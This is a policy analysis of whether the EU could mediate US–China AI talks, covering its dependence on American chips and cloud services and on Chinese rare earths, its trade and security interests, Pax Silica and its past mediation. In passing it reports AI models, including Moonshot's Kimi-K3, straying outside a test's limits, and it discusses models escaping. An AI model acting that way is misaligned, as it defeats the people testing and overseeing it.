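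By early December, no report had emerged that the meeting had taken place. Three other events are easy to confuse with it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed the information requests at an International AI Summit in Dublin in October. The EU's leaders met in Dublin on 13 November to hear Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI. Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) reports that competitiveness came first on their agenda. National officials on the EU's AI Board discussed recent incidents and the automation of AI research on 18 November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention a gathering of laboratories.

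There is no public sign that von der Leyen has invited a Chinese laboratory. The European Commission's summary of her speech refers to "the main frontier labs" without naming a country, but Soares and Jahangir describe the plan as bringing together leading American ones. Including Moonshot would make sense for safety, since its Kimi-K3 model strayed outside the limits of a test much as the American models did. A meeting of American companies alone might improve their safety practices, but it would not show that Europe can bring the United States and China together.

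The speech may also have lost the EU some standing in Beijing, because "pace the frontier" is Amodei's slogan. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, a critic of large technology companies, complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied his rhetoric "almost wholesale". China's foreign ministry could easily extend its charge of fearmongering to von der Leyen for repeating the slogan.

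There is no direct evidence that it has done so. The Chinese news service Cailianshe reported the invitation without comment in *冯德莱恩：将邀请人工智能前沿实验室就发展节奏展开对话* (2026), carried by Sina. Von der Leyen's announced plans include the pacing Amodei proposed but not his chip controls, so Beijing could treat them as a different and more acceptable proposal. A Chinese diplomat might still ask why Europe backed an American company's plan instead of drafting its own.

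Her position is unwelcome in Washington too. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to a Politico report that Uuk summarises, and American officials argue that slowing down would help China. The EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Virkkunen is pressing for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. After the Democrats' victories in November, the *Financial Times* reported that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would make such a pact easier to reach, in Uuk's summary. That hope is sensible for a government campaigning for a treaty, but Trump would be unlikely to accept a mediator that hoped to benefit from his weakness.

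Inviting DeepSeek or Moonshot to the laboratory meeting would be an easy way to test Europe's standing with both powers. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to let the company attend, and the American laboratories, or their government, would have to decide whether to meet with it.

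## European dependence on American and Chinese technology

European companies and governments rely on American firms for most of their cloud computing, AI chips and frontier models, and on China for many of the raw materials their factories need. The American or Chinese government could cut off some of these supplies to punish a European mediator for an unwelcome proposal, and each knows the other could too.

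### How dependence weakens a mediator

A supplier can influence a mediator without making a threat. Suppose European investigators have to decide whether the American or the Chinese account is right in each of 100 disputed AI incidents, and each side is right in 50. With good evidence and without outside pressure, the investigators would get all 100 right. But if fear of losing American chips led them to side with Washington in half of the cases where Beijing was right, they would back the American account 75 times and be wrong in 25 of those. Beijing could not tell which 25, so it would discount all 75. Washington would have good reason to believe the 25 findings against it, which is Kydd's argument about bias again. Beijing might be just as suspicious of investigators who had resisted the pressure, because it could see Europe's dependence but not how the investigators had reached their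 decisions.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace this kind of power to the networks that carry money, data and goods. These networks tend to centre on a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). It can also collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect"), which they say gives it advantages, including in negotiations. The state also needs suitable laws and agencies. In their account, the United States could make internet companies hand over data but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

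Europeans felt the chokepoint effect in 2018. That May, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions that also applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. European governments protested, but many European companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran because they needed access to the American financial system.

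Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to create a chokepoint, because targets can buy elsewhere if it is only the largest supplier. His examples are the dollar, which is used in nearly 90% of foreign-exchange transactions, the American company Nvidia, which has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products.

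### What each power could withhold

The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Some of these supplies could be cut off much more easily than others. The timings below are rough estimates, and only the one for raw materials has a large-scale precedent.

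| Supply | Who could withhold it | How soon Europeans would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Washington, through sanctions or orders to American providers | Within hours or days |
| AI chips | Washington, through export licences | Within months, as new data centres stall; installed chips keep working |
| American frontier models | Washington or the developers | The same day, though users could switch to weaker models |
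| Open-weight Chinese models | Beijing or the developers, for future releases only | Slowly, because users keep their copies |
| Critical raw materials | Beijing, through export licences | Within weeks, as stocks run down |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers held about 15%, according to the research firm Synergy. Washington would hurt its own companies if it cut off the whole continent. Anu Bradford says in Carnegie Europe's 2026 podcast *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?* that many large American technology firms earn 20% to 25% of their revenue in Europe. Cutting off a single institution or official would cost these firms much less.

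For a mediator, the panopticon effect, meaning America's ability to obtain information through networks its companies run, may be the more serious problem with American clouds. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. Chinese negotiators would therefore want to know where a European envoy stored notes on the least Beijing would accept. A small mediation team could protect its notes fairly cheaply by using its own isolated computers, but it would also have to convince the Chinese that it was doing so.

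Europe depends most heavily on foreign suppliers for AI hardware. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a presentation by a Commission official, reports that a few companies based outside the EU supply nearly all the AI chips and server racks in Europe's data centres, and calls this a "chokepoint". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 member states, including Poland and Portugal, while exempting the other ten. The rule was meant to keep chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but it had shown that Washington could treat EU members differently from one another.

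The Gulf states have more experience of this pressure. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, recounts how in late 2023 the United States effectively stopped shipments of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because of their ties with Chinese technology firms. The Emirati company G42 sold sensitive Chinese-linked holdings to reassure Washington, and later gained assurances of access to American chips. The Gulf states still want to be a neutral hub for AI and have kept other Chinese partners, but the pressure changed how a company in a would-be neutral country dealt with China. Beijing would fear the same effect on a European mediator that needs Nvidia's chips.

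The US government can also restrict access to frontier models, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to block access to its latest ones. A lasting restriction would weaken the EU as a regulator too. The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so if American developers stopped offering their newest models there, the AI Office would lose much of its legal basis for examining them. It would then learn less about them that could help the EU mediate.

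China has less power over the models Europeans use. Developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. Beijing could stop future releases, but Europeans could turn to open models from the French company Mistral or from American developers, so this supply fails Fishman's test for a chokepoint. Chinese models slightly reduce American leverage because they give European companies an alternative, though those companies would still run them mostly on American chips.

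Raw materials give China much more power. In her September 2026 address, von der Leyen said that the EU was more than 80% dependent on China for many critical raw materials and 90% dependent for some rare earths. She said that the electric car, chip, battery, clean technology and defence industries need these materials.

### Supply as pressure since 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The rule was a response to American tariffs, but it applied to buyers everywhere. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) reports that within weeks procurement managers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies. By early June some European makers of car parts had shut down production lines. In October China announced wider controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with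 small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the wider controls for a year, but the April licensing system remained.

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the loss of technology and production to China. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company was to escape US trade restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

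On 4 October China retaliated against the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe. By the end of the month, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico and European carmakers were warning of stoppages. China began to allow exports again after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, though the dispute within the company continued. Much of the relief came from a deal between the United States and China that Europeans had no part in negotiating.

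European worries about American cloud services rest on a smaller and more disputed case. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account, but Microsoft said that it had never stopped providing services to the court. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. The case is uncomfortable for a would-be mediator because Khan was an international official whose work Washington objected to.

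China has since made its threats more systematic. Noah Barkin told Carnegie Europe that in spring 2026 Beijing issued two decrees, on industrial supply chains and extraterritorial jurisdiction, in which it effectively threatened to retaliate if Europe reduces its reliance on China. Chinese officials have been telling Europeans that "your best friend is gone", meaning the United States, and that any concessions must come from Europe. Barkin thinks that if Europe imposed sanctions over an invasion of Taiwan, China could respond in a way that would essentially shut down production in European factories. A government that thinks it can coerce Europe in this way has little reason to give it the respected role of mediator.

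### What Europe could withhold in return

Both powers also need the European market. Barkin says China does about a third of the world's manufacturing but accounts for only about 13% of global demand, and that it needs European buyers more as the American market closes. Bradford argues that American technology firms need Europe too, and thinks Europeans underrate their own strength. By Fishman's test, however, the single market is a weaker tool than a chokepoint, because exporters who lose some sales in Europe still have customers elsewhere.

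The EU's main legal tool for using its market in this way is the anti-coercion instrument, which took effect in December 2023. If another country tries to force a policy on the EU or a member state through trade or investment, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts. A qualified majority of governments can decide that coercion has taken place, so no single country can veto the decision. But the Commission may take about four months to examine a case, and the governments about two more to decide, before the EU tries to negotiate. By comparison, a shortage of rare earths in 2025 stopped European production lines in about two months.

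The EU came closest to using the instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland. Several politicians, including Emmanuel Macron, called for its use, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. In a *Guardian* article, Rosa Balfour, who hosted the Carnegie Europe podcast, attributed his retreat to the financial markets but noted that the EU had finally made an economic threat of its own.

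ASML passes Fishman's test easily. The Dutch company alone makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan use these machines to make Nvidia's chips. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry but, Barkin says, has found no substitute for ASML.

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China in several steps, all of them after American requests or pressure:

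- In 2019 it let an export licence for an EUV machine lapse, and China has never received one.
- In January 2023 it reached an understanding with the United States and Japan on wider controls. From that September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the more advanced of its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.
- In October 2023 Washington extended its own controls to two less advanced ASML models because they contained American parts.
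- In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those two models under its own licensing, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

Dutch ministers described the export controls as their own national security decisions, and they did not immediately give Washington everything it wanted. ASML still made roughly a third of its 2025 sales in China. Even so, the Dutch have used Europe's strongest technological advantage to support American policy, and they are not known to have won any American concession on AI in return. This gives Beijing more reason to see them as aligned with Washington than as having independent leverage.

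ASML would also be hard to use in mediation. If an EU envoy offered China more advanced machines in return for limits on training runs, the Dutch government would have to approve the exports, because licensing is a national decision. Washington could probably block them too, since ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. Withholding machines from American chipmakers or their Taiwanese suppliers would take effect slowly, because installed machines would keep running until they needed parts or service, and it would eventually reduce Europe's own chip supply. Threatening to do so might deter Washington from cutting Europe off, but it would do little to help an envoy win a concession on AI.

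### The Dublin meeting and the plans to reduce dependence

António Costa wanted EU leaders to discuss both "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on governing AI when they met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reports that a note prepared for the leaders listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models among the technologies Europe buys from abroad.

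Von der Leyen said afterwards that Europe needed at least €500 billion in investment. Reports differ on what the money would cover. *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), from the Austrian news agency APA and published by trend.at, mentions computing power and European frontier models, to be paid for by private investors and the next long-term EU budget. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) links the figure to technological sovereignty more broadly. The figure is an estimate of need, and the EU has not adopted it as a funding target (EconoTimes, *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need*, 2026). Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal, and the leaders plan to return to AI on 5 February 2027. Macron wanted European companies to get their first large contracts in Europe, which would take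 business from American suppliers.

The most concrete plan is to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres where European companies and researchers could train and run models. The EU opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. Four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), or at least 600,000 in total. They would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres, according to the Associated Press report *EU's 10-billion-euro push for AI gigafactories aims to close tech gap* (2026).

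The EU's AI Gigafactories have a headline cost of €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public money. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and Open Future expects member states to match it, which would cover about 7% of the total. Most of the remaining public money depends on the 2028–2034 EU budget, and Stanciuc reports that a dispute among member states over that budget has held up the project. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments would mostly pay by promising to buy computing time, so private investors would have to provide most of the €4–5 billion or more that the Commission expects each site to cost.

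In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids to build AI gigafactories from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of early bids does not prove a lack of interest. Under the timetable in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU would choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites would open within 18 months, around the second half of 2028. That may be too late to meet the deadline set by the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, who gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, or until the end of May 2028 at the latest, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

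Gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but increase its need for American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure the chips, european.cloud (2026) reports, and the EU said in its 2025 trade deal with Washington that it intended to buy American ones. An EU programme for European AI chips would test prototypes, develop the best into complete racks and then buy pilot systems. Ceccarelli puts the cost to the EU at about €140 million, and the total with national contributions at up to €280 million. Even the larger sum is less than 1% of the planned spending on gigafactories. If work starts in early 2027 and takes the expected 42 months, the pilots will finish in mid-2030.

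Europe could reduce the pressure more quickly by stockpiling raw materials. Von der Leyen plans a European Corporation on Critical Raw Materials to buy and store them. Europe would still depend on Chinese refineries, but if factories had a year's supply of magnets in storage, Beijing could no longer stop them within weeks by cutting off supplies. A European mediator would have time to finish a round of talks before production suffered.

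### Whether dependence on both powers makes Europe even-handed

Supporters of European mediation can reply that Europe needs both powers and therefore wants peace between them. Events in 2025 give this argument some support. European factories ran short of magnets because of a tariff war that Europe had not started, and supplies of Nexperia's chips recovered only after Trump and Xi had met. Europeans would gain from a calmer relationship whichever side made the larger concessions. Mediators usually have interests of their own, and many of the countries that might take the job also depend on both sides. Singapore, for instance, buys American chips and trades heavily with China.

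But wanting calm does not make a mediator believable, since Kydd's argument applies to any mediator that mainly wants a deal. And if European investigators were afraid to blame either Washington or Beijing for an incident, they would tend to call the evidence inconclusive, which would be impartial but would not establish who was responsible.

Europe's dependence on one power also does not offset its dependence on the other. For AI, Europe relies far more on the United States, which supplies the chips, cloud services and most of the leading models, and also helps defend Europe. China's leverage is strongest over Europe's factories. Europe might therefore give way to Washington on access to chips and to Beijing on trade, which would give each power its own reason to distrust Europe.

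Europe's dependence matters more for some mediating roles than for others. A government that provides a building for talks gives neither power much to punish, and an envoy who carries messages mainly needs secure computers. Inspectors are much more exposed, because their findings could sink an agreement that one side wants or damage its reputation. The verification tools that CFG wants Europe to supply would also have to work on chips that American and Chinese companies design. European engineers would need those companies' technical help to build a reliable monitor, and Washington or Beijing could tell the companies to refuse.

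## What the EU wants from the outcome: its trade and security interests

The EU would have its own interests in any AI agreement between the United States and China, even if neither threatened Europe's supplies. Some of these interests are compatible with being a mediator. For example, Europeans would be safer if the two countries warned each other about escaped models, and the EU can want that without caring which side concedes more. But it stops being neutral when it would gain more from some terms than from others.

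On some subjects the EU mainly wants the United States and China to reach a deal, while on others it also cares about the terms. If a deal were certain, Europeans would hardly care whether it gave a government two hours or six to report an escaped model, but they would care a great deal which Chinese companies it allowed to buy better American chips. The EU accuses some Chinese companies of supplying Russia's war, and European firms compete with others. Wanting a deal on any terms can make a mediator's warnings hard to believe, as in Kydd's model, but it does not bias the mediator toward either side.

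### Security

Of the EU's 27 member states, all but Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong to NATO. The alliance's mutual-defence clause mainly covers attacks in Europe and North America, so it would not oblige them to fight China over Taiwan. But they rely on American forces to deter Russia, and those forces increasingly use AI. An agreement that slowed America's military AI more than China's would weaken Europe's main protector, so most European governments would want terms that kept the United States ahead.

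The war in Ukraine has made China a security problem for Europe as well. In July 2024 NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war, mainly because Chinese companies sell Russia parts that its arms factories need. Beijing denies supplying weapons. According to press reports, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kaja Kallas in July 2025 that China could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States would then turn its full attention to China. An EU envoy on AI would normally report to Kallas.

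The EU has responded with sanctions. In July 2025 it sanctioned two small Chinese banks, and China retaliated the next month against two Lithuanian ones. That October the EU sanctioned two Chinese oil refineries. On 9 June 2026 the Commission proposed its 21st package of sanctions against Russia, which would bar 14 more mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies from buying EU goods. Beijing called the measures illegal and demanded their withdrawal, according to Zhou's *Foreign Ministry calls for withdrawal of illegal EU sanctions against China* (2026).

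European governments have also restricted Chinese suppliers of telecoms equipment. EU guidelines of January 2020 encouraged them to keep "high-risk" suppliers out of sensitive parts of their 5G networks. In June 2023 the Commission said Huawei and ZTE were riskier than other suppliers, and in January 2026 it proposed a law that would make restrictions compulsory. *Europe is caught in a squeeze between the US and China* (Brown, 2026) attributes the limits on Huawei to American pressure. These restrictions would be awkward for a European verification service, which would have to ask Beijing to trust European monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres while the EU refused to trust Chinese equipment in its own phone networks.

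### Trade with China

The EU's trade deficit with China was €360 billion in 2025, or about €1 billion a day, the figure von der Leyen complained of in September 2026. Lamy, Köhler-Suzuki and do Prado (2026), of the Jacques Delors Institute, report that China's exports to the United States fell 23% year on year in the first half of 2026, while its exports to the EU rose 5%. Opinion in European industry has changed too. Volkswagen was among the carmakers that opposed EU duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and its chief executive now wants duties on Chinese plug-in hybrids.

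EU trade defences work more slowly than Chinese export bans. In July the Commission began investigating cheap Chinese duck meat, and the next day China temporarily banned all exports of helium, which European chipmakers need. Beijing cited shortages caused by the war in Iran. Lamy and colleagues concede that this may have been the real reason, but note that an EU investigation of one product takes months, while China can cut off supplies to a whole industry in days.

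The Commission wants to move faster. On 23 November it opened an investigation that could lead to tariffs or quotas on materials for defence, renewable energy and transport, according to Euronews' *Brussels opens new front in trade battle with China* (2026). On 9 December it proposed a package called DiversifyEU. The package includes limits on access to the single market and a goal that no outside country should supply more than 65% of any strategic raw material, according to ABC News' *EU rolls out economic defenses aimed at China in all but name* (2026), an Associated Press report. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had promised that the new market-access tool would be neutral between countries. China apparently did not believe this, since it had already threatened to retaliate, according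 to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026).

The EU and China are still talking. In June they set up a consultation mechanism with four working groups, according to Ng's *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (2026). When ministers met in Beijing on 8 and 9 October, China offered to keep speeding up export licences for rare earths and magnets, and both sides agreed to warn each other before adding the other's companies to export-control lists. They also reached an understanding on hybrid cars. The next talks are a video conference in January and a meeting in March 2027, according to the Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026).

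An EU envoy on AI would therefore need Beijing's trust while Šefčovič was demanding Chinese trade concessions, and Beijing could link the two sets of talks. But the deficit might give Europe a reason to favour China on one point. If Washington lowered tariffs in return for Chinese limits on AI, some of the Chinese goods now going to Europe might go to American buyers instead, which European manufacturers would welcome.

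### The deal with Washington

In July 2025, Donald Trump and von der Leyen agreed on an American tariff of 15% on most European goods, and the EU was to remove its duties on American industrial goods. They published fuller terms on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), in which the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

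The EU also plans to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern". This plan matters more for mediation than the chip purchases because American officials often use that phrase to mean China, as the South China Morning Post noted at the time. In return, Washington would try to make chip exports to Europe easier once the requirements were in place. In the same statement, the two sides promise to cooperate on export controls and against other countries' restrictions on critical minerals.

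Beijing could reasonably read this as taking sides. China would most want an AI deal to loosen chip controls, and the EU has said it will help make those controls work. The EU also has a material reason to help, because its own chip supply is part of the bargain. If the EU proposed keeping a particular control, a Chinese negotiator would wonder whether the agreement needed it or the EU was keeping its promise to Washington.

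The promise is weak, however. The German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out that the statement is not legally binding, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) described both the chip purchases and the security commitments as provisional. No EU law implementing the security clause has been found.

But neither side has withdrawn the clause, and the rest of the deal has gone ahead. The European Parliament approved the tariff cuts on 16 June 2026, after Trump threatened "much higher" tariffs if the EU did not act by 4 July, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026). In July, BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the agreement's implementation.

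Since then Washington has put the bargain in doubt. In November the US trade representative found that 14 economies, including the EU and China, had unfairly built more factory capacity than they needed. He proposed tariffs of 15% on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese ones, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). HuffPost Greece reported that the Commission rejected the accusation and told Washington to respect the 15% ceiling in their deal.

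### American pressure on EU digital rules

The US government began complaining about European regulation well before the AI Act was enforced. In early 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs over European digital taxes, fines and rules. The rules at issue were chiefly the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful and illegal content. According to CEPA, the EU was by then simplifying the AI Act partly to appease the Americans. It had also withdrawn a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI.

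The EU has not conceded everything. In the joint statement it promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and ruled out charging internet companies for using European networks, but it did not agree to repeal either law. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

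Because of this quarrel, the EU would also want an AI agreement to preserve its power to regulate American developers, whereas Washington might demand lighter European rules in return for accepting the EU as mediator. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) expect that commitments made to avoid American tariffs and export controls will continue to shape European AI policy. Beijing would have reason to worry about what else the EU might concede to the United States.

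### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition to compete with China. EU representatives attended the launch, but the EU did not sign the founding declaration. In April 2026 Calcara and Meyers still thought a grand strategic agreement on AI between Europe and the United States was not feasible.

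The EU joined two months later. French officials had been among the loudest sceptics, presenting the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour, and several member states had begun to join on their own. On 3 June the member states' ambassadors approved EU membership without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the declaration, in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The European Parliament had not debated it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026).

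The Commission's reasons for joining Pax Silica were secure supply chains and new business for European companies, and it established beforehand that the declaration was not legally binding. An EU member can still sell to China. But Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, welcomed the signature as a sign that "aligned economies" were building the future together with "less dependence on adversaries" (Brussels Report, 2026). The group also includes Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, so it is unlikely to see the group as purely commercial.

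Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also members, so Beijing could not easily reject a European mediator for this reason and then accept either of them. If the choice depended only on alliances, Beijing would find Switzerland easier to accept.

### A worked example: slower training for better chips

Under a hypothetical draft agreement circulated by an EU envoy, for two years neither the United States nor China would train a model with more than 10^27 operations, and outside inspectors would check the largest data centres. In return, Washington would let Chinese companies buy better chips than the H200. None of the three governments has published a position on such a deal, so the preferences below are inferences from their interests.

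| Term | Washington would probably want | Beijing would probably want | The EU would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in China may buy chips | Nobody with military links | As few exclusions as possible | Nobody who supplies Russia's war |
| How many chips | Too few to threaten the American lead | As many as its companies can use | European orders filled first |
| Chipmaking machines | Controls kept | Controls loosened | Controls loosened equally for European and American makers |
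| Limit on training | One that preserves the American lead | One that lets China catch up | One that European developers will not soon reach |
| Rare earths | Reliable supply for American factories | Licences kept as leverage | Reliable supply for European factories |

The EU would side with Washington on restricting who can buy AI chips, and might be stricter. Calcara and Meyers recount that Trump has been willing to sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee. European governments worried about Ukraine get no share of that fee, and they have more to fear than Washington does from chips reaching Russian weapons makers.

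Europe's commercial interest in chipmaking machines is closer to Beijing's than to Washington's, because China is a large market for ASML. Calcara and Meyers report that some European policymakers suspected that earlier American controls favoured American toolmakers, which regularly received licences while the Dutch government held ASML back. The EU would want to prevent a repeat, though some of its governments would put security first.

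The EU's interest would differ most clearly from those of the United States and China on the limit on training. Its larger planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips each. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic for a recent Nvidia chip, a 100-day training run at one site could use about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. A limit of 10^27 operations would allow that run. A limit of 3 × 10^26 would stop it after 35 days, while one of 10^28 would let laboratories with much larger data centres pull far ahead again. The EU would have a reason to recommend 10^27 even if the safety evidence supported a lower limit.

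The EU's interests in chips and minerals would conflict with those of both the United States and China. European data centres might have to wait longer for chips if Chinese companies could order the same ones, although Chinese demand for the H200 has reportedly been low. A deal that guaranteed magnets to American factories could mean that European factories are supplied last.

Calcara and Meyers write that European leaders already fear this sort of bargain, worrying that Trump will tighten or relax export controls to get a deal with China in negotiations that exclude Europe. That is a good reason for the EU to want to take part, but as a party defending its own interests rather than as a mediator. The research on bias suggests that mixed preferences need not disqualify a mediator, but the EU would have to admit to them, because both governments could easily work them out.

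The EU would have much less at stake in an agreement limited to accidents. Contact points, definitions of an incident and deadlines for alerts would barely affect European trade, and Europe's alliance with the United States would matter less because neither Washington nor Beijing would be giving up military strength. But if the agreement obliged laboratories to hand over technical details, the EU might worry that American models used by NATO forces would become easier for China to attack.

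### Have disputes with Washington made the EU more independent?

Some writers think Europe has become more acceptable to Beijing because of its quarrels with Trump. Franklin (2026), in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that China had good reason to distrust middle powers that agreed with Washington on most military and economic issues, but that the dispute over Greenland and the wider rift now leave room for "real dialogue and influence". Franklin does not expect China to treat Europeans as allies, and wants them to campaign for AI safety rules, which is different from mediating.

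Brown goes further and wants Europe to join the two powers' talks. He points out that Europe agrees with China more than with the United States on climate change, and he sees Brussels and Beijing as agreeing on AI's benefits and threats. Von der Leyen also changed her tone in her September speech. Ian Lesser observes in the German Marshall Fund's *The EU State of the Union Address* (2026) that she never mentioned the United States, although much of what she said about independence was plainly a response to it. She invited the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, a leading critic of American policy, and proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member.

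The EU's actions in June 2026, five months after the Greenland crisis, are better evidence of what it wants than its speeches. On 3 June the Commission presented a "technological sovereignty" package to reduce reliance on foreign technology, including American cloud services, and the ambassadors approved membership of Pax Silica the same day. The sanctions proposal against Chinese companies followed on 9 June, the Parliament's vote on Trump's tariff deal on 16 June and the Pax Silica signature on 25 June. On 29 June Šefčovič met China's commerce minister in Brussels, and they agreed on the new consultation mechanism.

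The EU was trying to depend less on the United States and China while still talking to both. But when it had to choose a side on China's access to AI technology, it moved closer to Washington, partly to avoid tariffs and partly because several member states wanted to. That choice matters more for a mediator in AI talks than disagreements about Greenland or climate change.

The EU's distance from Washington has not brought it much closer to Beijing either. The Associated Press notes that China lost two important friends among EU leaders in 2026, when Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán and Pedro Sánchez's government fell in Spain. The Chinese press also welcomes European independence only in some forms. *When 'overcapacity' bites back, European Commission starts crying foul* (2026), a Global Times editorial carried by People's Daily Online, urges Europe to seek "strategic autonomy, not strategic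 dependence", but China Daily's *'De-risking' is EU's pretext for protectionism* (2026) attacks the sovereignty package meant to provide that autonomy.

The EU could show its independence more convincingly by dropping the security clause from its deal with Washington or leaving Pax Silica. Neither commitment is legally binding, so it could do both without breaking a treaty. There is no sign that the Commission is considering either step, and Trump might well respond with tariffs or slower chip deliveries.

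## The EU's record as a mediator: Iran, Kosovo, climate and Ukraine

The EU has usually had allies and interests of its own when mediating, so its record shows how much these matter. The cases can be compared by who asked for the EU, what it did, what leverage it had, what the parties agreed and how much of the agreement lasted. Iran is the closest parallel to AI, because the dispute was technical, any agreement depended on inspections, and one of the adversaries was the United States.

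### Iran up to the 2015 deal

In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were investigating nuclear work that Iran had hidden, including uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The Bush administration wanted to take the matter straight to the UN Security Council. Neither the United States nor Iran had asked for a mediator when France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, approached Iran late that summer. Javier Solana, then the EU's High Representative, joined them in 2004.

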